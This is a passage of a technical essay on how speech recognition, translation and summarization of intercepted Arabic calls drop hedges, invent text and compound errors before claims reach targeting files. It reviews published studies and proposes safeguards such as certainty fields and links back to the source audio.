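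Palestinian Arabic can mark negation with a single consonant. "Biddi" means "I want" and "biddish" means "I don't want", so speech recognition that misses the last sound on a bad line reverses the meaning. A yes-or-no question often has the same words in the same order as a statement. "Khaled jab il-ghrad" can mean "Khaled brought the stuff" or "Did Khaled bring the stuff?", depending on the speaker's pitch. If the transcript has no question mark, a translator has to guess from the reply.

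Other phrases are transcribed correctly but are easy to mistranslate. "Ala asas" literally means "on the basis", but in Levantine speech it often means "supposedly". Speakers may add "inshallah", literally "if God wills", to a firm promise, or use it to express a hope or politely avoid promising anything. If a translator leaves it out, a vague answer can become a commitment, while a literal translation may sound like religious fervour to an English reader.

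Languages also mark hearsay differently. Turkish has a verb ending, "-miş", that can show that the speaker heard about an event or inferred it. "Gelmiş" can mean "he came, apparently", so a translator who writes only "he came" drops the hedge. Hearsay is easier to translate from Arabic, where "biqulu" corresponds closely to "they say".

Mistranslation can also make speech sound less serious. In 2024, the translation tool on the social network X turned a Palestinian girl's "Uncle, they are shooting at us" into "Uncle, they beat us up".

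There is less experimental evidence on translation than on summarization. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, note that hedging varies considerably between languages, but they tested only English. Earlier research they cite on repeated machine translation measured changes in facts and meaning, not in certainty. Neither reports how often software drops hedges when translating from Arabic.

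### Why a summary sounds surer than its source

A model summarizing a call in two sentences must cut something, and hedges are easy to cut because the sentence is still complete without them. "They say Khaled will come if the road is open" can become "Khaled will come".

But models drop hedges even when the text doesn't need to be shorter. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. The paraphrases tended to sound more certain, and differences in length did not fully explain this.

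Training may be another cause. Earlier research found that the human raters whose preferences shape the models penalized expressions of uncertainty in answers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) suggest in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that this teaches models to write confident, widely applicable statements. That is plausible, but the earlier research concerned answering questions, so it does not establish why a model drops a hedge when it rewrites a text.

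Models may also imitate the style of the document they are asked to write. When Belem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to report the same findings in the style of The New York Times, it changed the certainty of 75% of them, compared with 48% when it paraphrased them. Journalists' own reports on these findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, although the journalists may have had more information and other goals. Similarly, asking a model to write a standard intelligence report could make it sound more certain than asking it to say what the caller said.

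### How often the doubt disappears

To measure certainty, Belem and colleagues showed another model the original and rewritten texts, unlabeled, and asked which sounded more certain. They also had 129 people judge 240 pairs. The people often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25 out of 1. The model matched their average view better than a typical individual did. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction is fairly clear, since most models raised certainty in their rewrites 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

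Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one rewrite and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, however, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. A claim from an intercept may also go through several rewrites before it reaches the people who plan the strike.

The rates were lower when models worked on whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not fully checked the method against human judgments.

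A test of medical summaries gave much worse results. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia", and sorted the statements into five levels, from definitely absent to merely something to check. They then asked three models to summarize the documents for the next clinician. When a summary mentioned a condition at all, it kept the original level less than half the time. Multiplying their published rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives this breakdown:

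| Out of 100 statements in the documents | Plain request | Request to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the summary | 45 | 32 |
| Present at the original level | 24 | 42 |
| Present as a definite fact | 23 | 17 |
| Present with another change, or unclassified | 8 | 9 |

A missing statement is not necessarily a mistake. About a third of the statements were plain denials such as "no pneumonia" rather than expressions of doubt. A program extracted the statements, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct on average, so some of the apparent losses may be scoring errors. Even so, the models added caution to only about 2% of the statements they kept.

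Peters and Chin-Yee studied a related error, in which a summary's conclusion is broader than its source's. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for results that had changed from past to present tense, lost their limits on who or how many they applied to, or become recommendations. The same change in a summary of an intercept would turn "Khaled brought Adel a battery on Sunday" into "Khaled supplies Adel with batteries". The second version turns one errand into a role, which is what an analyst needs for a target file. The broader claims in the study often still contained "may" or "suggests", so a check that only counted hedges would miss them.

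They also compared some of the models with people. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries experts wrote for a medical digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. This supports the case for linguists who know their subject, but not for people in general. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on through the media.

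*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) is the experiment closest to an intercepted call, because it used speech. A small language model summarized transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about health. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "I wonder" and "kind of", fell from about 4.6 per 100 words to 0.9. Formal expressions of doubt became slightly more common, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The summaries turned hesitant talk into tidy explanation, but they did not simply replace "maybe" with "definitely", since words expressing certainty also became rarer.

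Some of that loss is harmless, because "kind of" is often a filler. But the tidier text seemed to mislead a second model, which had to decide whether each video was medically sound. It identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts, but only 32 from the summaries. However, it also wrongly rejected six of the ten sound videos when given the full transcripts, compared with two when given the summaries. An analyst could similarly misjudge a caller who is plainly guessing, because the summary may remove the signs that he is unreliable.

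### Asking the model to be careful

Telling a model to preserve uncertainty usually helps. Du and colleagues told models to rely only on the document, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. This raised the share of statements kept at the right level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was only 63%.

Belem and colleagues combined three instructions: keep the meaning, invent nothing and leave the certainty unchanged. The share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the overall bias but does not help a person whose file contains one of the increases.

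When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models a vaguer instruction, not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek drew such conclusions in 46 of 100 summaries of medical abstracts after a plain request, and in 87 after the request for accuracy. Only 20 of the abstracts drew them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24 with the request for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they have not tested this.

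It therefore seems sensible to tell the model to keep words such as "might", "if" and "they say", and to test that instruction on the model in use. A good result for one model or task may not carry over to another. The Claude models in the 2025 study did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the abstracts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that inflated certainty in 2026.

The same applies to temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting, whereas Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They measured different errors in different models, so neither result justifies a general rule.

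### A near miss in the OECD's incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of harm and potential harm from AI. One entry, *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon*, summarizes coverage of the Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of AI. It states that "Faulty translations and misidentification led to wrongful targeting, including high school students". The Associated Press had reported that the students "could have been wrongly flagged" if an officer had not noticed the mistake.

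The summary has some basis in the agency's reporting. An officer told the agency that he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad translations, and the system did misidentify the students. The agency's sources also said that AI errors, together with other intelligence, can lead to wrongful deaths. But the summary joins these separate points into one chain of events that ends in civilian casualties, and a reader could easily conclude that the military had attacked the students.

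A language model wrote the summary, but it may not have introduced the error. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OpenAI's o3-mini writes each summary from the three top-ranked articles about an event, taken from different outlets. It is unclear which articles it used here, or whether the Associated Press's was among them. The entry's explanation uses the phrase "Israeli regime", which does not appear in the agency's article and may have come from another outlet or from the model.

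Other outlets had changed the story. The Associated Press wrote of fears that AI tools were contributing to the deaths of innocent people. Quds News Network's *They Make More Targets Faster* reported as fact that the systems had been involved in "killing innocent people". There is no evidence that the monitor used this article, but the change shows that a hedge can be lost before any model summarizes the text. The summary could be faithful to the articles behind the entry and still be wrong if those articles had already left out the officer's intervention.

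Translation may also have played a part. Another entry, OECD's *Microsoft and Google Criticized for AI Aid to Israeli Military* (2025), is an English summary of coverage from Turkish outlets. An employee interrupted a speech by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, to protest the company's work for Israel, but the entry lists Suleyman among the employees who protested.

The lost condition matters because the monitor classifies cases by whether harm occurred. An "incident" involves actual harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly lead to it. The officer's story about the students describes a hazard, but the summary's version describes an incident. The entry as a whole may still belong under "incident" because the full coverage also included a strike that killed civilians. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not verify outlets' information. Someone would have to compare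 the three articles with the summary to find where the students' story changed.

### Giving doubt its own field

One remedy is to have the model fill in a form as well as write a summary. For the call about Khaled, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Khaled will bring "the thing" tomorrow |
| Speaker | Samir |
| Speaker's source | "They", unidentified |
| Certainty | Possible ("might") |
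| Condition | The road is open |
| Unclear | What "the thing" is |

A reviewer is more likely to ask about a missing source when a form lists it as "unidentified" than when a smooth sentence leaves it out. But the model still has to fill in the form correctly, and a wrong entry under "Certainty" could look more official than a wrong verb in a sentence.

The nearest test of such a form is encouraging. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and asked it to label the certainty of one statement in each. It chose the right level out of five in 78.4% of cases. When it summarized whole documents without special instructions, it preserved the right level in only 46% of the statements it kept. The tasks are not directly comparable, since the model was told which statement to judge in each extract. Still, the gap suggests that models often recognize a hedge they would drop from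 a summary.

In Du and colleagues' study, the model was very good at recognizing definite denials and weakest on "possible", the level that includes "might". It did better on "possible" when it labelled several statements together, so filling in one form for the whole call may work better than labelling one claim at a time. The researchers did not test fields for conditions or speakers, or whether such a form leads to better decisions.

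Another option is to check the finished summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary presents a conditional claim as definite and whether it attributes claims to the same people as the source. A reviewer or a second model could answer these questions for each claim that might enter a target file. Belem and colleagues propose having software reject any rewrite that changes the level of certainty, but they have not tested this.

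Software could also quote the caller instead of paraphrasing him. Wake and colleagues tried this approach when they had a model pick out health-related sentences word for word. The rate of hedges did not change significantly, but in the eight videos they checked, the model missed 653 of 845 relevant sentences. Quoting preserves the wording of the sentences the model selects, but the model can still leave out a sentence that explains them.

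A model should drop hedges that are only filler and keep those about who someone is, what he does, or what he intends to do and when. People hesitate constantly when they talk, and an analyst sorting through hundreds of calls does not need every "kind of". If every line contains "may", analysts will also find it harder to tell a rumour from a plan.

A summary can keep the important doubts without getting longer. "Unconfirmed: Khaled may bring something tomorrow" has six words, the same as "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow". The first version still leaves out the condition about the road, which may be acceptable if the analyst is only deciding whether to open the call. If the call is going to support a nomination, the file has room for the caller's whole sentence, which is only 13 words in English.

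## Measurements of errors passed along the processing chain

Faithfulness scores for clean text cover only the last step of the chain, not the mishearings and mistranslations that can come before it.

Suppose Adel tells Samir in Arabic that his car still won't start. The Arabic word for "car", "sayyara", differs by one consonant from "tayyara", which means "aircraft". On a bad line, the recognition software transcribes "tayyara", and the translation model produces a fluent English sentence, "The aircraft still won't start". The summarizer, which is instructed to report anything of military interest, writes "Adel is repairing a drone", since a drone is the aircraft a private person is most likely to own.

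Each processing step removes evidence of a possible error. The recording had a crackle where the consonant should have been, and the recognition software may have rated "tayyara" (aircraft) only slightly more likely than "sayyara" (car), but the transcript contains only the chosen word. An English reader of the translation can't see that the two Arabic words sound alike, though an aircraft that "won't start" might still seem odd. The summary removes that oddity, along with the only hint that "the thing" Khaled may bring is a car battery.

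### Counting wrong words

Engineers usually judge recognition software by its word error rate. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, describe it as a count of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), meaning wrong, missing and extra words. Dividing by the number of words the speaker really said (N) gives the rate:

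word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Dropping "the" from the 13-word sentence about Khaled gives a word error rate of 1 ÷ 13, or 7.7%. Replacing "Khaled" with "Walid", or "is open" with "isn't open", gives the same rate. In another call, replacing "two" with "ten" would count no more than omitting an "um". A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the names, negations and numbers are right.

The error rate also does not measure how believable an error is. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins". An invented sentence can permanently change the reader's opinion of the speaker, even in a transcript with a similar error rate.

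The error rate can also overstate the errors in dialectal Arabic, because the dialects have no standard spelling and a correct word in an unexpected spelling counts as wrong. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) report in *NADI 2026* that one common spelling difference accounted for about 2% of the measured errors in one task of a contest on Arabic dialects. They expect the full effect of spelling to be larger.

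Even so, the error rates are high. In the contest's low-bandwidth test, the best team had a word error rate of 43.2%. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, had a rate of 81.4% without adaptation. The organizers had reduced the recordings to half the sampling rate of an ordinary phone line, so normal calls should give better results. But in another test, which used undegraded recordings in a mix of unlabeled dialects, the best rate was still 44.2%.

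The winner's error rate in the low-bandwidth test was 19.8% when measured by letters instead of words. Many of the wrong words were probably off by only a letter or two. An error that small could be a harmless spelling variant, or it could change the word for car into the word for aircraft.

### What later steps cannot recover

Information theory sets a limit on repairs, called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the speaker said, Y the transcript and Z the summary. If the software makes Z from Y alone, then

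I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If the Arabic sentence that can mean "Khaled brought the stuff" or "Did Khaled bring the stuff?", depending on pitch, is equally likely to mean either, the recording carries one bit about which was meant. Both recordings produce the same unpunctuated transcript, which carries zero bits about the meaning, so a summary made from it also carries zero, however capable the model that writes it.

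The theorem allows some repairs. A model can turn "violence" back into "violins" because the word "orchestra" survived. It can also draw on earlier calls in which Adel complained about his car, but those calls are outside information, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. The correction would then rest on what Adel usually says, and could be wrong if he actually talks about an aircraft.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, measured how much of the loss from transcription errors a better language model can recover. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, mixed in noise, transcribed the result with Whisper, and gave the transcripts to four language models along with a clean written passage that contained the answer. Stronger models gave much better answers but recovered little of the loss, since under the heaviest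 noise all four fell to between 63% and 71% of the score they achieved with perfect text.

A single misheard syllable can change a question's meaning, as when a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty". Across 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the smallest model gave the exact answer 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the full set of questions in perfect text. Jung and Choi also warned the models that the question might contain recognition errors, but this made almost no difference to the two largest models and made one of the smaller ones noticeably worse. A model summarizing an intercept would have a harder task, because it has no clean passage to compare the transcript with.

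Asking a language model to correct the transcript can introduce new errors. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a simple request to correct Chinese transcripts raised the character error rate from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly because the model added text. A longer procedure, which first looked for likely errors and then verified each answer, reduced the rate from 5.1% to 4.7%.

### Three steps at 95% each

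Suppose that speech recognition, translation and summarization each preserve a claim 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three preserve it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. About one claim in seven is lost or altered, although each component looks good when tested separately.

Errors are independent if a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next. Real errors often cluster, because a mumbled sentence full of slang is difficult for every step. Suppose nine calls in ten are clear and every step handles them perfectly, while in the tenth each step preserves only half the claims. Each step still averages 95%, but the chain now preserves 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5³, or about 91% of claims, compared with 86% if errors were independent. In the difficult calls, however, seven claims out of eight go wrong, and people who expect to be overheard may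 well make more of those calls.

The result can also be worse than 86%. A company may have measured its translator's 95% rate on clean transcripts, but a real transcript contains errors in the surrounding words. If those errors lower the rates for translation and summarization to 90% each, the chain preserves 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%.

Experiments disagree on how much noisy transcripts harm summaries. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark that includes medical conversations in African-accented English, supports the view that the harm is greater. Language models summarized both human and machine transcripts, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning showed no significant difference between the summaries. But when a language model graded the summaries on specific criteria, many models scored lower on machine transcripts, by 2 to 5 points on average, apparently because of a loss of medical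 detail that the similarity measure did not detect.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for meetings. Summary scores stayed nearly the same across recognition systems of different quality, and the paper concludes that language models are very good at recovering from transcription errors. This is evidence in favour of machine summaries, at least for learning what a meeting was about. People in a meeting repeat the important words, so a summarizer that misses one mention usually gets another, but Adel may say "sayyara" only once. Because of the same robustness, a reader can infer very little about the quality of a transcript from a good-looking summary.

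### When few calls concern weapons

Even an accurate chain can produce mostly false reports if it searches for something rare. Suppose 1% of calls concern weapons, and the chain reports weapons talk in 90% of those calls and in 2% of the others. These are illustrative numbers, and they would be good ones for a difficult dialect. Out of 10,000 calls:

| | About weapons | About something else |
|---|---|---|
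| Calls | 100 | 9,900 |
| Reported as weapons talk | 90 | 198 |

Of the 288 reports, 90 are correct (about 31%). The same calculation applies to the mistranslated word for "payment". Catching every weapons call would raise the share of correct reports to only 34%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 48%.

The share of correct reports also depends on how the service chose the calls. If 20% of the calls on a phone concern weapons, about 92% of the same chain's reports are correct. Analysts can therefore trust the same sentence much more when it comes from a phone with a well-founded link to weapons. But if the phone is on the list because of an earlier false report, the analyst may assume 20% when the true share is still 1%.

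### One call counted as two sources

A second report can greatly strengthen a weak first one if it is independent. In the example, a weapons call is 45 times as likely as any other call to produce a report (90% ÷ 2%). The first report therefore raises the odds of a weapons call from 1:99 to 45:99, which gives the 31% probability above. An independent second report with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by 45 again, raising the probability to about 95%.

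Suppose both reports are summaries of one transcript, one in a daily digest and the other in Adel's profile. The second repeats the misheard word and adds almost no evidence, so the probability stays close to 31%. An analyst who sees two differently worded documents could easily mistake them for two sources and put the probability at 95%. The same mistake can happen if the service monitors both phones and files one recording under Adel and another under Samir. Attaching the call's time and a unique identifier to every summary would expose most such duplicates.

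Running different models on the call helps only if they make different mistakes. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), which reports on a contest in translating Arabic dialects, found that choosing among several systems' translations could improve the result substantially. It also warns that systems with correlated errors may reinforce one another without adding independent evidence. Speech recognizers with different names may also share mistakes. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained other recognizers, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on text that Whisper had generated.

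### Text that nobody spoke

Recognition software can also invent words where nothing was said. Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short English clips through Whisper in spring 2023. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find invented text, the researchers ran the clips twice and checked by hand the passages that changed between runs.

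The researchers found invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed inventions that came out the same both times. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, made-up names or false relationships. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate in such cases, which makes the invented part more believable.

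Inventions were more common in clips with long stretches without speech. Phone calls often have such stretches, for example when someone searches for a pen or puts the phone down to fetch another person. One call can also contain many clips. If each clip had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, a call of 50 clips would contain at least one about half the time.

Whisper soon improved. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, 12 still produced invented text, and a random sample of 250 other clips produced one new case. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the 187 clips. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison shows little about where the other systems might fail.

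Later tests found the same weakness in other companies' models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) used a set of noise recordings for which the correct output was no text. Of three newer recognizers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. These rates are much higher than Koenecke's 1.4% because the clips contained no speech. They show what can happen when no one is speaking on a call, but they don't measure how often a typical call is transcribed wrongly.

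How often Whisper produces text from audio without speech varies widely between tests. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of inputs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.9% on a different set of audio. They reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

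Some of the phrases that speech recognition invents are easy to remove. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most common ones for software to filter out. This should work for stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching", which few analysts would believe anyway, but not for an invented sentence about a killing that appears only once.

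Language models are unreliable as a second check on transcripts. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 35.7% of the text Whisper invented. GPT-4o mini caught 62.6%, but only 30.1% of what it flagged was actually invented. Results improved with a newer model and a description of what Whisper typically invents. Transcribing the audio twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, is a simpler precaution, though it misses invented text that appears both times.

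### Skipping the transcript

A model that takes audio directly avoids the loss of information in transcription. Jung and Choi compared their chain with one such model, built on nearly the same language model as the chain's last step. On clean speech, the direct model scored 0.850 and the chain scored 0.813, where 1 is a perfect score. In the heaviest noise, the direct model scored 0.630 and the chain scored 0.518. In several examples, the direct model answered correctly where the chain failed because of one misheard character. These results fit the theory, but the test used a single synthetic voice and one direct model.

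Results for Arabic dialects are less clear. Much of the evidence comes from IWSLT, an annual evaluation of speech translation that drew 32 teams in 2025 (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*). One task was to translate North Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Lebanon and Syria, into English. Jon, Ben Kheder and colleagues (2025, *ALADAN at IWSLT25 Low-resource Arabic Dialectal Speech Translation Task*) kept their cascade from the previous year and trained its translation step on a new collection covering five dialects. Chellaf, Elleuch and colleagues (2025, *LIA and ELYADATA systems for the IWSLT 2025 low-resource speech translation*) tried both designs for Tunisian Arabic but only a cascade for North Levantine.

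Teams still build cascades partly because training data is scarce. A direct system needs recordings paired with translations, whereas a cascade can learn recognition from one collection and translation from another. Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2025) had no such pairs for North Levantine, so they trained a direct system on machine translations of transcripts. A system trained this way can learn the mistakes in those translations.

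Translation quality also varies greatly between dialects. The best system in the contest that Sullivan and colleagues describe had a BLEU score of 14.2 for translating eight dialects into English. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The system scored 27.5 for Jordanian and 20.3 for Palestinian speech, but 8.5 for Moroccan and 0.4 for Emirati, so an average across dialects is a poor guide to how well a call in any one of them will be translated. BLEU penalizes good paraphrases, so a score of 20 does not mean that 80% of the content is wrong.

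Direct models can detect tone, but they don't necessarily convey it. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well speech-to-speech translation systems conveyed what a speaker was trying to do with his words. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. Errors can also be harder to trace without a transcript.

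### English summaries of foreign speech, tested on readers

MATERIAL, a US intelligence research programme funded by IARPA, came closer than any of these studies to testing the whole chain, including the reader. It asked teams to build systems that let an English speaker search foreign-language recordings and texts. For each query, the systems returned documents that seemed to match, with a short English summary of each. The reader used the summaries to decide which documents to pass to an analyst who knew the language.

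The *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan IARPA MATERIAL Program*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that each summary was meant to show whether a document was relevant to the query, not to summarize it in general. The readers were online workers, not intelligence analysts. Mistakenly discarding a recording is still relevant to targeting, because the discarded call could be the one that clears someone.

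McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021) published their team's results in *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*. The "irrelevant" documents in this table are those the search returned by mistake.

| Language | Relevant documents that readers rejected | Irrelevant documents that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 68% | 8% |
| Tagalog | 58% | 6% |
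| Somali | 48% | 14% |
| Farsi (speech only) | 23% | 16% |
| Kazakh (speech only) | 9% | 33% |

Readers using the early Swahili system threw out two thirds of the documents they should have kept. Readers using the later Farsi and Kazakh systems threw out far fewer, though the languages and methods had both changed. These systems all predate today's language models, which would probably write much better summaries.

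The Kazakh system had an extra step meant to put the search term into the summary if there was evidence that the translator had missed it. The team tested several versions on 1,000 pairs of queries and Kazakh documents whose original summaries lacked the search terms. The most aggressive version reduced wrongly rejected documents from 36% to 13% but raised wrongly accepted ones from 34% to 80%. In intelligence work, if an analyst searches for "rocket" and software adjusts the translation to include "rocket", the summary will seem to confirm the suspicion that prompted the search.

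In *What Set of Documents to Present to an Analyst?*, Schwartz, Makhoul and colleagues (2020), from another MATERIAL team, measured whether readers improved on the machine's selection. Their score rewards finding relevant documents and penalizes selecting irrelevant ones. On Lithuanian audio, the machine alone scored 53.9. Adding the readers' judgments raised this to 55.0, while perfect readers would have raised it to 64.6. Readers removed some irrelevant documents but also discarded relevant ones, which nearly cancelled the benefit.

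The survey *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) suggests using search in foreign-language speech for triage, with expert speakers of the language then working on the selected recordings. MATERIAL followed that plan, with a bilingual analyst at the end. An analyst who nominates a target from the English summary alone skips the stage meant to catch errors from earlier in the processing chain.

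### Passing doubt down the chain

Recognition software can produce a confusion network instead of a single transcript. The network lists the possible words at each point in the recording, with a probability for each. For Adel's call, it might list "tayyara" at 0.55 and "sayyara" at 0.45.

*Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes another MATERIAL system that used such networks. One part of the system scored how well a passage of speech matched an English word. It multiplied the probability that the speaker had said a given foreign word by the probability that this word translated as the English one, and kept the highest product. If "sayyara" means "car" with a probability of 0.9, Adel's sentence scores 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41, for "car". A transcript containing only "tayyara" would score zero or close to it, and a search for cars would miss the call.

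The system had the best scores of three teams on speech in Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian, but its speech scores were still 4 to 12 points below its text scores on a scale where a perfect system gets 100. Agarwal and colleagues did not report how much the confusion networks contributed, so the result supports the design as a whole more than it supports the use of those networks.

Combining several recognizers is another way to use alternative transcripts. The winner of the low-bandwidth Arabic test combined four, and its word error rate was 7 percentage points lower than that of the runner-up, which used one. The two teams also differed in training data and other methods, so the combination may not explain the whole gap. Running four recognizers takes more computing power, but a service could run all four only on calls that might support a nomination.

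Confidence scores can help after the summary as well. When Schwartz and colleagues combined the readers' judgments with the machine's own confidence that a document was relevant, the score for Lithuanian audio rose from 55.0 to 57.9. They tuned the combination on the same data they used to measure it, so the gain may be slightly too high. In the test on noise recordings, the model in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, trained to recognize an uncertain signal, wrote text for only 4.5% of files, compared with about 25% for the best other recognizer.

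None of these experiments tested whether a target analyst makes better decisions when the summary shows the alternatives. Showing them would take only a few extra words, as in "Adel's car (possibly 'aircraft', recording unclear) won't start".

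## Tests of links from summary claims to source audio

A note such as "recording unclear" helps only if someone who knows the language can find the doubtful word and play it. A provenance link connects a claim in a summary to the words and the stretch of audio that support it. For the claim about Khaled, a complete link would have these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim in the summary | Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow. |
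| Supporting words in the translation | "They say Khaled might bring the thing tomorrow, if the road is open." |
| Matching words in the transcript | "Biqulu Khaled yimkin yjib il-gharad bukra, iza it-tariq maftuh." |
| Time span in the recording | 1:42 to 1:47 |
| Storage and access rights | The service still has the recording, and the analyst may play it. |

An analyst who opened this link would see in the translation the "might" that the summary left out, even without knowing Arabic. The other parts of the link are still needed because the translation can expose only errors made in summarization.

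### Finding the right seconds

Software finds the time span by forced alignment, which uses a recording and its transcript to estimate when each word starts and ends. The aligner converts the transcript into the expected speech sounds, cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second, and scores how well each slice fits each sound. It then searches for the best match that runs through all the sounds in order. The alignment is "forced" because the aligner has to fit the transcript to the recording even if the speaker said something else.

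The aligner gives every word in the transcript a time span, which is useful when the transcript is wrong. If it contains "tayyara" (aircraft) where Adel said "sayyara" (car), the aligner usually matches the wrong word to the moment when he said the right one, so a listener who plays that moment can correct the transcript. Transcripts will contain many errors. In *Almieyar* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic dialects, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had a word error rate of 33.6% on Levantine speech. The aligner also has to give an invented sentence a time span, and a listener who hears only silence there can tell that the sentence was invented.

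The timing itself is rarely a problem. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models and 9 commercial services on English speech with hand-marked word boundaries. The widely used Montreal Forced Aligner, given a correct transcript, was off by an average of 21 milliseconds on clean conversation and 36 on degraded audio. Whisper's own timestamps were about 150 milliseconds early. An analyst would hardly notice errors this small, since a player can start two seconds before the marked word.

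Laughter and loud noise cause larger errors. Wagner and Zusag (2026), in *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*, found that one version of the Montreal aligner was off by 174 milliseconds next to a laugh. When the noise was as loud as the speech, another version with its default settings returned times for only 1.4% of the words. Widening its search restored full coverage, but a service would have to know to change that setting. These tests used English. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026) describes a multilingual aligner, but its hand-marked test data were all Chinese. How well any of these tools handles a Palestinian phone call is an open question.

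A search can also skip the transcript. *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had an audio model process a long recording in 20-second windows and estimate whether each would help answer a question. The model then answered from the best minute. On one set of recordings of 35 to 79 minutes, that minute at least partly overlapped the right evidence for 88.5% of questions, compared with 58.8% for a search of the transcript. Given the right excerpts, the model did no better with audio than with text on questions about what people said, but it did 8.6 points better with audio on questions about sounds and voices. This approach might help find passages that speech recognition has garbled, although the recordings were only in English and Mandarin.

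### From Arabic words to English words

To give an English word a time in an Arabic recording, software must also link the translation to the original speech. In *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation*, Hu, Puvvada and colleagues (2025) aligned speech with its transcript, matched each transcript word to a word of the translation, and copied the times across. They used these examples to train a model that translates speech and writes the times itself. Its start times were off by an average of 204 milliseconds, and by 323 from German into English, probably because German word order differs more. The model's translations also became noticeably worse. The tests covered English, German, French and Spanish, and the reference times came from other software.

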